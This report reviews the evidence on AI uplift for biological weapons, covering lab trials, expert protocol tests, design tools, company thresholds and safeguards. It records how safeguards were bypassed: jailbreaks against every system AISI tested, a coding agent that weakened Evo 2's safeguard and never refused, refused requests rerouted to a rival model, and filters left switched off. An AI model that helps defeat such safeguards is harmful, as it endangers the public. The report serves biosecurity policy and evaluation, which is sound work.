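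The results for individual tasks fit this explanation less well. Growing cells is a manual skill that people usually learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the group without AI managed it, and AI's benefit was clearest there. AI did worst in assembling DNA, part of which a person can do entirely on a computer. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and materials. If a lack of manual skill had been the main obstacle, AI should have tended to do worse with growing cells and better with assembling DNA.

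Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, investigated this for SecureBio and RAND by reading the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They found that only 29 of the 77 people used both the right DNA pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41% of those 29. The original analysis had recorded 56 people as requesting the right pieces, but many of them had requested several, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. The original figures imply a success rate of 21%, and they made it look as though the other 44 people had failed at the physical work.

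The 41% may be too high for novices in general, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers, and the others might have failed at the bench even with good advice. Still, the new count changes the explanation for many of the failures from a lack of manual skill to bad advice. Bad advice goes away as models improve, while a lack of manual skill can be overcome only with practice or by having somebody else do the work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and that the 2025 models performed much worse on badly written questions, which novices are likely to ask.

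Participants' skill in using AI is a third possible explanation. The AI group sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% of its members never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Luca Righetti of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, helped to run the trial. He points out in a personal post that such a trial measures the model and the user's skill together. Uplift could therefore grow as users improve, but there is little evidence for this so far. Neither participants who used AI more nor those who uploaded more images did significantly better at growing cells.

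The conditions of the trial also limit how far its results apply to a real attempt. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and each task was separate, so nobody had to carry a whole project from start to finish. This made success easier than it would be outside the trial. But participants worked part-time for only eight weeks and were not allowed to study at home, while a determined person might keep trying for a year. The 5% and 7% figures are therefore not estimates of the share of untrained people who could make a dangerous virus.

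### Forecasts, cost and results that age

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The 17 virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%. The "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, came closest, predicting 8% and 16%. The groups of forecasters were small, so the differences between them could be luck.

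These errors matter because much of the debate about AI and biological weapons has relied on expert judgement. Specialists may forget how hard their own work is for a beginner. When the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the chance of people causing a very large outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. They also gave a median estimate of 0.7% for the case where a repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without it. Although these figures are only opinions about risk, they show that the forecasters thought a laboratory trial worth taking seriously.

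Righetti would like such trials to run about every six months. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which Righetti compares with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Righetti sees money as a smaller obstacle than finding people who can organise the work, since this trial took four people more than a year. Righetti also expects trials of other threats, such as teams of experts working on new designs, to be much harder to run.

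The larger difficulty is speed, because developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. Righetti therefore suggests using benchmarks to check each release and trials to check the benchmarks, but accepts that this works only where a company can tighten a model's safeguards after releasing it. The approach does not work for open-weight models. Righetti also wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because safeguards take months to build.

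No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have come out by early December 2026. The forecasters expected that 7% of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If they are right about 2026, a repeat of the same size will almost certainly be inconclusive, because telling 7% from 5% would take about 2,200 people in each group, by the same formula as before. Researchers would do better to choose in advance a main outcome that about half the participants can reach, or to score how far each person gets.

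The UK's AI Security Institute found that AI makes a non-expert almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute also said that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a chatbot's help. But a good plan is only the written part of the work, and five people in the Active Site trial succeeded at hard laboratory tasks without a chatbot, so the important measure is how many more succeed with one. Hong and colleagues place the institute's work among earlier laboratory studies that were very small, short or both.

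Another design might show more directly how quickly such results go out of date. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers gave people the same programming task and randomly assigned them an older or a newer Anthropic model. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight. The task did not involve biology, and the speed-up may not carry over to a laboratory. But a biological trial could use the same method, giving one group the models of mid-2025, another group current models and a third only the internet. It could then measure both today's uplift and how much it had changed since the first trial.

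### A checklist for the next trial

1. Count the people who succeeded before looking at any percentage or ratio. If moving two or three of them to the other group would reverse the result, it is weak evidence in either direction.
2. Find the main outcome that the researchers registered in advance, and give less weight to anything they chose after seeing the data.
3. Read the whole interval. If the largest benefit it allows would justify a new law, the trial has not shown that the law is unnecessary.
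4. Check who took part, and how much biology and laboratory work they already knew. Some biosecurity researchers think that trained people are the more important group to test.
5. Check which models the participants used, whether safety filters were on, and how well people had learned to use the models. A result from models a year old is probably a low estimate of what current ones can do.
6. List what the organisers supplied, such as a laboratory, materials or expert help. A real attacker would have to find each of these.
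7. Ask whether failures came from bad advice or from poor handling, since newer models may correct the advice without improving anyone's hands.

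## Judging help to trained scientists, AI agents and biological design tools

Trained biologists have much of the manual skill that the novices in the laboratory trials lacked, so AI might help them mainly by filling gaps in their knowledge. In a trial by Anthropic, biologists with AI wrote better laboratory plans than biologists with only the internet, but every plan still contained errors that would make it fail. In another test, an AI engineer with no background in biology used an AI agent to alter a biological design tool in a weekend.

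### Trained people or novices

Some people who study these risks expect AI to make trained people dangerous well before novices, since trained people can get more out of a model and act on its advice. A model that can guide a beginner through a whole project has probably already helped people who lacked only one or two parts of what they needed. If so, trials with novices would reveal the danger late. Aum Shinrikyo's scientists and the 2001 anthrax letters offer some historical support for this view.

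The usual reply is that few people have the skills and access for an attack, perhaps 30,000 by an estimate that Peppin and colleagues cited. They are already constrained, because they tend to work among colleagues who might notice something odd and because they have careers to lose. There are so many more novices that even a tiny chance of success for each could add up to a substantial risk.

Some invented numbers show what this disagreement depends on. Suppose a country has 100 million untrained adults and 100,000 trained biologists, and one person in a million in each group wants to cause mass harm. That makes 100 untrained people and, on average, 0.1 trained ones. If an untrained person has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of success and a trained person has a 1 in 100 chance, the expected numbers of successful attacks are:

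Untrained: 100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001

Trained: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

The trained group is a thousandth the size of the untrained group but accounts for ten times as much risk. If AI doubled each trained person's chance of success, it would have to multiply each untrained person's chance by eleven to add as much risk. But if untrained people started with a chance of 1 in 1,000, they would account for nearly all the risk. The dispute therefore depends on how likely an untrained person is to succeed without AI, not just on the size of each group, and nobody has measured that likelihood for a real weapon.

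The two groups also overlap. A biologist who has never worked with viruses is nearly a novice at parts of a virology project, and most of the trials with professionals recruited people with roughly this background.

### Trials with professional biologists

Anthropic describes one such trial in its system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026. Biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a difficult virus. Published research already describes the procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic used a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and also had it attempt the task as an agent, without a biologist.

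| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six others who had only the internet. But nobody wrote a complete protocol, and even the best attempt had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would count as a notable result.

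An average of 4.3 failures means that a protocol got about 76% of the critical points right. If each point were independent, the chance of getting all 18 right would be 0.76 to the power of 18, or about 0.7%. The same calculation gives about 0.03% for Opus 4.6 and 15% for an average of 1.8 failures. So making modestly fewer errors can greatly raise the chance of a flawless plan, though the chance remains small. Real errors tend to cluster, though, and a scientist could correct some of them after a failed experiment. Anthropic stresses that even a perfect protocol would leave a difficult laboratory procedure to carry out.

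Only 18 people took part in this trial's comparison between Mythos Preview and the internet. The total of 33 participants sometimes cited also includes ten people who used the older Opus 4.6 and five agent runs. The average scores sometimes cited are 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it, but the score without AI is uncertain. *Section 2*, a summary of that part of the card, gives 0.27 for the control group, possibly because Anthropic's chart also includes an earlier trial. The counts of critical failures are a safer guide, and they relate more directly to whether a protocol would work.

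The earlier trial compared ten biologists using Opus 4.5 with eleven using only the internet, and Anthropic reported a 1.97-fold uplift. Nearly doubling a score on a written protocol is a substantial improvement, but it doesn't mean the biologists became twice as likely to produce a virus. The newer Opus 4.6 led to more critical failures than Opus 4.5 did, but comparisons between models in these trials are rough. The Opus 4.6 group had three days to complete their 16 hours, while the Opus 4.5 group had four, and with ten people in each group the difference could also be luck.

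Anthropic also gave ten biologists Mythos Preview and up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological attack. The graders found no plan that was likely to succeed and to which the model had contributed a lot, and thought the results were similar to those for earlier models. The trial had no internet-only group, so it is evidence about the quality of the plans but not about uplift.

Specialists in virology and biological defence could already construct largely feasible scenarios, so Anthropic asked them to rate how much the model helped. On a scale from 0 to 4, a score of 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and 4 means its insights are comparable to a world-leading expert's. The median score for Mythos Preview was 2, and nobody gave it a 4. Several specialists thought the model helped most where the user knew least, but one of them cautioned that people may not notice errors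 outside their own field.

### Generalists against specialists

AI could also let an ordinary biologist do work that normally requires a rare specialist. Anthropic tested this in June 2026 with Claude Mythos 5 on a defensive task, designing a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, each worked with a partner skilled in using AI. Two of the three generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

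Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The teams had 16 hours, which would make them about 36 times as fast, assuming eight-hour days. But no team did the task without AI, so this figure rests on expert opinion, and the laboratory forecasts showed that experts can be badly wrong about such things.

Anthropic repeated the exercise later in 2026 with Claude Mythos 5.1, using two specialist teams and three generalist ones. The specialists did slightly better, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. Seven of the nine participants who rated the task thought it would have been impossible without the model. With such small groups, it isn't surprising that the order of the teams changed. The similarity between the specialists' and generalists' work is more interesting, because it appeared both times.

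The generalists did less well when the task was an attack. In a separate trial of Mythos 5, five teams planned a catastrophic biological scenario. Each team had a biologist, an AI specialist and someone with operational experience, and all of their plans had critical gaps. The results suggest that success at a difficult piece of biology does not carry over to a whole weapon project. They don't show that defence is easier than attack, because the crop exercise and the attack trial had different tasks, teams and graders.

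Anthropic's testers also noticed that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. The model rarely invented references but sometimes misrepresented a paper's findings, an error that only a reader who knew the field was likely to notice. This supports the view that scientific training makes AI more useful to a user. SecureBio reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5.5, which often gave general direction on sensitive questions but withheld practical detail. Its reviewers expected this to limit how much the model helped novices but thought experienced people might still benefit, since they can supply more of the detail themselves.

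Anthropic concluded that neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 could replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. But it thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success". It based this view mostly on ratings and exercises involving few people. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (CB means chemical and biological), agrees that the model probably could not replace such experts. It criticises Anthropic for relying on perhaps fewer than ten experts and for disclosing no independent check of this conclusion. Independent testing would be especially useful because the company that sells the model also chose the tasks and the standard for passing them.

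### What design tools can and cannot do

Some biological design tools predict what a molecule will look like or do. With others, a scientist specifies a property and the tool proposes molecules that might have it. *Generative AI for Biosciences* (2025) gives the example of esmGFP, a protein that scientists designed with AI to glow. Its sequence was very different from those of natural proteins, and experiments confirmed that it glowed.

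In 2025, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine assessed the dangers of biological design tools in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. The committee judged that the tools could design relatively simple things such as individual molecules, which could include toxins. It thought they could give only limited help with altering existing viruses. It found no tool that could design an entirely new virus, and biologists lacked the data to train one. The committee also stressed that someone would still have to physically make anything the tools designed.

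The finding about new viruses is now partly out of date. Later in 2025, King and colleagues used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested almost 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Viruses that infect bacteria can be far simpler than those that infect people, and the researchers started from a well-known one, so this doesn't establish that AI could design a new human virus. Still, the result means that a legislator should not treat the Academies' report as a permanent limit on what AI can do.

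The high failure rate in that experiment also shows why a design is only a proposal. A tool's predictions become less reliable as a design moves further from the examples the tool was trained on. A change that improves one property of a living thing may also damage another that the tool didn't account for. Scientists find out whether a design works by making and testing it, often many times, though a good tool can reduce the number of attempts.

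General-purpose models are beginning to do some design work. Anthropic and Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, gave models a task that Dyno had also set for 57 people with skills in both biology and machine learning. The task was to predict how well RNA sequences performed and then design better ones. Mythos 5.1 beat at least three-quarters of the people at design and nine-tenths at prediction. In one of its eight attempts, it beat the best person at prediction.

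OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sounds more reassuring. Astra scored below the warning level on all four of OpenAI's new biological design tests. In one, it had to rank altered virus shells, of a type used in gene therapy, by how well they would package DNA. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation to the real order. Astra scored 0.528, below the warning level of 0.600 but above the 0.288 scored by a simple method using an existing protein model.

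The companies' results don't really conflict. Anthropic compared its model with people who had done the same task, while OpenAI set its warning levels partly by asking experts what score would be worrying. A model could match skilled people on a short design task and still score below OpenAI's warning level. Neither company's tests required the model to take a design through repeated laboratory experiments, so the tests measure a useful part of the work but not the ability to produce a weapon.

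### Agents as operators of design tools

RAND notes that AI agents may lower the expertise needed to use design tools. A user can describe a goal in ordinary language, and the agent can choose a tool, write the code to run it, inspect the output and try again. The user no longer needs to know how to program, but someone still has to judge whether the goal makes sense and whether the result is believable.

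AI agents are already fairly good at rebuilding and using biological AI tools. SecureBio asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rebuild published tools from the papers that described them, and its versions achieved 82% of the originals' performance on average. SecureBio's biologists thought the model gave experts meaningful uplift on dual-use tasks, but still needed human input because its judgement was limited. *2025 in Review*, an account of SecureBio's work (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), says that agents use protein design tools effectively but inconsistently.

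In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a 2026 article for the research institute GovAI, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that agents open design tools to less experienced users and can also let experts try many more designs. They add that agents might help people remove a tool's safeguards or build new tools.

The three researchers tested one of these possibilities. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no previous biology experience, used a coding agent to weaken a safeguard in the design tool Evo 2. The work took a weekend and cost about $760, and the agent never refused. The altered tool improved on the data used to alter it, but its improvement on new data was not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues consider the present risk low because other public tools already perform better.

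This was a single attempt by someone who knew a lot about AI, with no comparison group. An expert had earlier taken several weeks to do similar work, but Lukosiute benefited from code that other scientists had published since. The case is good evidence that a person can alter a design tool without biological training. It is much weaker evidence about people who lack both biology and engineering skills, and no evidence about making anything in a laboratory.

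Better agents may not be enough to produce much more dangerous tools if the necessary data don't exist. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, an earlier version of the protein tool AlphaFold 3, cost about $1 million in 2021 and could cost as little as $50,000 with 2026 hardware. The protein data used to train it had taken decades and about $12 billion to produce. An agent can make programming much cheaper, but that doesn't supply experimental results that nobody has collected. The researchers are unsure how often data will be the limiting factor, since some narrow tasks may need very little and agents may also help assemble scattered public data.

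Design tools also differ widely in how dangerous they are. The Frontier Model Forum focuses on tools that materially help people design or engineer biology or plan experiments, especially when agents use them. A law that treated every biological AI tool as suspect would mostly affect people doing ordinary medical research. What a person was trying to make is likely to be a better test for an offence than which software they used.

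### Automated laboratories

In an automated laboratory, robots do some of the physical work by following digital instructions. Some companies run these laboratories for remote customers. If AI agents could write reliable instructions for the robots, people might need less of the manual skill that novices lack. SecureBio tests whether agents can program a liquid-handling robot, as part of a set of tasks on which GPT-5.5 outperformed the median human expert. The robot test covers only the code for a routine procedure, not a whole experiment.

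Feeding the laboratory's results back to the model would be the larger change. An agent could propose an experiment, receive the measurements and plan the next one, learning from failures that a design tool could not predict. OpenAI tried a version of this with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 proposed changes to a routine laboratory protocol over several rounds of experiments, using the results of each round to plan the next. The experiment tested how well the model could improve a method, but did not compare scientists with and without AI.

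Automation would probably help trained people first, because they can tell whether a machine has done what they wanted. It might later help novices, but they would need access to the equipment, and robots would carry out their mistaken instructions too. A company that runs experiments for others can check its customers and keep records. A private group with its own robots would avoid those checks, but it would need money and someone able to maintain the machines.

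### The missing laboratory trial

No public laboratory trial appears to have measured how much AI helps trained people. The trials with professionals tested written plans, and the laboratory trials tested novices. Combining their results to estimate how much AI would help a professional in the laboratory would be a mistake. A biologist who writes a better plan with AI might have found the same errors at the bench without it, or a small correction from AI might save a skilled person months of work.

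Trained scientists are hard to study because they differ so much in experience. Someone three years past a PhD and someone who has run a virology laboratory for twenty years are both experts, and in a small trial the difference between them could hide any effect of AI. A crossover trial would reduce this problem. Each scientist would do two harmless tasks of similar difficulty in random order, one with AI and one without, so researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions.

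Suppose that a task takes scientists 20 hours on average, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 10 hours, and that AI saves 4 hours. For 80% power, a trial with separate groups would need:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² ÷ 4² = 98 people per group

If the time saved varied between people with a standard deviation of only 5 hours, a crossover trial would need:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5² ÷ 4² ≈ 12 people in total

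A few more participants would be prudent with so small a sample. The saving depends on finding two equally hard tasks, and on participants learning little from the first that helps with the second. Researchers would also need to choose tasks that some trained people fail. If everyone succeeded, the trial could show that AI saves time, but not whether it lets trained people do things they otherwise couldn't.

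## Safety thresholds and recorded misuse at AI companies

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model, and with what safeguards, before anyone can run the trials that would settle how much it helps people make weapons. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened their safeguards because their tests left too much doubt about what their newest models could do. None had shown that its model would let a novice make a weapon. Anthropic has also published five cases of possible misuse, but they involve working scientists whose purpose remains unclear.

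### The thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then use, known kinds of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons.

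OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, has a similar pair of thresholds, called High and Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. The table gives each company's lower threshold and the first model that led the company to act. Google DeepMind's threshold is from the version that applied in mid-2025.

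| Company | Help that reaches the lower threshold | First model that led to action |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, potentially catastrophic weapons | Claude Opus 4, May 2025: could not rule it out |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices with basic relevant training to create known biological or chemical threats | ChatGPT agent, July 2025: treated as High |
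| Google DeepMind | Significant help for a poorly resourced actor, substantially increasing the ability to cause mass casualties | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025: reached an early warning level |

The companies' baselines differ from those of the trials. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. For its higher threshold, Anthropic's baseline is a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. Crossing either threshold therefore doesn't show how much a new model adds to the tools available today, and it could add nothing to what people can already get from free models. An old baseline is still sensible for a company's own decisions, because each model might otherwise look harmless next to a slightly weaker one.

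### Why "cannot rule out" is not a finding

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds. Otherwise the model needed stricter safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), even if Anthropic had not shown that it was dangerous. According to a summary of the biological tests in the Claude Opus 4 *System card*, Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help the threshold described, and released it with the ASL-3 safeguards.

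A simple calculation shows why a company might act on weak evidence. Suppose that safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent an expected $1 billion of harm if the model really had the dangerous ability. They are worth having if the probability that it has the ability is greater than:

10 million ÷ 1 billion = 0.01, or 1%

A company could reasonably act even if it believed there was only a 2% chance that the model had the ability. The companies do not publish such probabilities, and the numbers here are invented. But a company that says "we could not rule it out" may have anything from a small suspicion to near certainty that the model has the ability.

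OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was applying safeguards as a precaution.

The judgement tends to carry over to later models. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 abilities because it was generally more capable than models the company had already "conservatively treated" that way. Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold. The growing number of models in this category is therefore weaker evidence of these abilities than it looks, since much of the growth follows from the original precaution.

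A company can also underestimate the risk. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes manage difficult practical work, but it involved chemistry rather than biology, and a single success does not show how many others tried and failed.

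Companies also have an interest in either result, because a warning can make a product sound powerful and a reassuring result allows the company to sell it more widely.

### The higher threshold and the newest models

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns whether a model can replace scarce experts. It is defined using a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. A model reaches the threshold if, with its help, the team could develop and use a new weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must be capable of consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

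Anthropic decided that neither Claude Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 reached CB-2 because it thought neither model could replace such experts. For Mythos 5, it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. For Mythos 5.1, it cited the model's weak new ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic still gave both models extra safeguards covering a wider range of dual-use biology.

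Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did not reach CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that no plan from its expert exercises had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of new models, agrees with the decision but wants Anthropic to say what score would have changed it. He also doubts that the method would give warning of a sudden improvement. Without a stated score, outsiders can check Anthropic's numbers but cannot tell whether it applied its own rule.

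The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may significantly help the relevant attackers but says they do not meet the new definition. Some of the models might therefore have crossed the old threshold.

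A fair argument for the change is that almost any good research tool gives an expert significant help, so the old wording could have covered models that added little to the danger. Replacing a specialist is also a more definite ability to test for. But a threshold is a weaker check on a company if the company can raise it as its models get close. Two statements that a model "did not reach the threshold" are comparable only if both refer to the same threshold.

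According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The current policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone because less careful companies could overtake a careful one that paused. GovAI notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union have built on policies of this kind. If a law refers to a company's own threshold without fixing the definition, the company can change what the law requires by rewriting its policy.

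*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 but adding warning levels between them, based on which obstacles a model helps people overcome. These levels would fit the evidence better than a single yes-or-no decision, because AI can remove one obstacle while leaving the others in place.

### What safeguards do and how they fail

Anthropic's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. The company also pays outsiders to find weaknesses, investigates suspicious accounts and protects the model's weights from theft. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access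 to Mythos.

Strict filters mostly affect innocent people because they far outnumber those with harmful aims. Suppose 10 of a million biology conversations are harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones. It would stop nine or ten harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce such mistakes, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology. The 85% figure can't show whether more harmful requests get through.

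The UK government's AI Security Institute said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its experts needed to defeat the biological safeguards rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Good safeguards therefore make misuse slower and harder, which may deter a novice more than a skilled team.

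The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The requests were not limited to biology, and a model can comply without giving help that works. These government tests are more independent than the companies' own, though Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, describe the American system as one of voluntary consultation.

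Safeguards can also fail because a company forgets to switch them on. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's biological filters did not run on its platforms for paid human feedback from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced some 133 million exchanges. The same error stopped flagged conversations from being recorded, so nobody noticed that the filters were off.

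Anthropic later had a model search these exchanges, which flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and a sample of the tests, and found a few dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse. The search could have missed conversations that did not look dangerous. Anthropic concluded that other gaps it did not know about were now more likely. It also raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from very low to low.

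Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such ratings have no strict definition. The correction therefore shows that Anthropic became more worried, but not how much more.

### Five cases of possible misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. It withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries because they might have legitimate reasons for their work and publicity could endanger them.

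The people involved had got around Anthropic's restrictions on where its models are available, and the company banned the accounts. In two cases, it gave this breach as the reason, so a ban does not mean the company found that someone was working on a weapon. A ban also may not last, since the operator of one service regained access within days.

The amount of help varied by case. In one, the filters on stronger models limited a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that these gave mainly clerical help. In another, a recent model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. In two more, the filters let most of the work through because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from getting help with known weapons, not to screen advanced research by professionals. None of the cases involved the Fable or Mythos models.

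These accounts do not measure uplift, because nobody knows how much of the work the scientists would have done without Claude. They also cover only the most notable cases. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions", it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

It was not clear from the conversations what the research was for. One project was to take place at a military institute, and one researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions in official progress reports vague. Both facts could point to a weapons programme, but armies also fund defensive medical research, and scientists keep unpublished work confidential for many reasons. The researchers themselves might not know the purpose. Anthropic notes that most of the thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed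 they were doing basic or defensive work. Even a complete record of a conversation would therefore give a prosecutor only weak proof of intent.

### Alarm and doubt

Anthropic saw the cases as evidence that dual-use research linked to "state actors of concern" was routinely getting around its access controls, not as evidence of imminent biological threats made worse by Claude. Some coverage went much further. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used Anthropic's models "to develop biological weapons".

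Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, was mainly alarmed by the lack of rules. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes him praising the company's efforts but warning that they were voluntary. He said no US policy requires developers to assess their models for national security risks from biology.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thought the cases were ambiguous. He told Gounder that the diseases involved were existing public health problems, so studying them was not suspicious in itself. He would want to know about the scientists' earlier publications, funding and institutions, and any other evidence that the country had a weapons programme, before connecting the research to one. Secretive access could be a warning sign, but it could also mean that scientists wanted the best tools for their careers. Another expert,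 who asked Gounder for anonymity, also thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers avoiding regional blocks.

Inglesby and Koblentz could both be right, because a company can find research that deserves investigation, in a country with too few rules for AI developers, without having found a weapon. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it published the cases (WDBO, 2026), which gave it a reason to appear vigilant but also a reason to avoid admitting that people misuse its products. Outsiders cannot check the cases because Anthropic withheld identifying details.

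### Models beyond a company's control

All these safeguards depend on the company running the model itself. Users of an open-weight model can remove them, so its developer cannot rely on them. Even with closed models, someone refused by one company can try another. In one of the five cases, Anthropic found that a service sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude was likely to refuse them.

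Distillation, in which developers train one model on the answers of a stronger one, creates a similar problem. Anthropic reports that a model distilled from Claude can gain dangerous abilities, including in biology, even when the copied answers contain little about the subject. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the new model. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models, but its claim is plausible because general reasoning also helps with biology.

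The protection that company controls give at any moment therefore depends on how much more the best closed model would help an attacker than the best open-weight model would. Trials whose comparison group uses only the internet do not measure this difference.

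## Judging the evidence on nanoscale weapons

Nobody can run an uplift trial for the most feared nanoscale weapons, because there is no working method for anyone to follow, with or without AI. There seems to be no such trial for other nanoscale weapons either. Legislators have to rely on physics calculations, expert opinion and legal argument, much of it more than ten years old.

### Materials, carriers and machines

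People use the word "nanoweapon" for ordinary arms that contain nanomaterials, for tiny carriers that could deliver a poison or germ, and for machines that remain hypothetical.

Nanomaterials are already part of military research. Nasu and Faunce (2010), in *Nanotechnology and the International Law of Weaponry*, list lighter armour, better sensors and more accurate small missiles among the actual or possible uses. They put the US Department of Defense's nanotechnology budget at about $460 million a year in 2008 and 2009. They would define a nano-weapon as any device that uses nanotechnology and is designed to harm people. This definition is much broader than one limited to weapons whose harmful effect depends on their nanoscale structure. It would include a rifle made lighter with a nanomaterial, even though that rifle harms people in the same way as any other.

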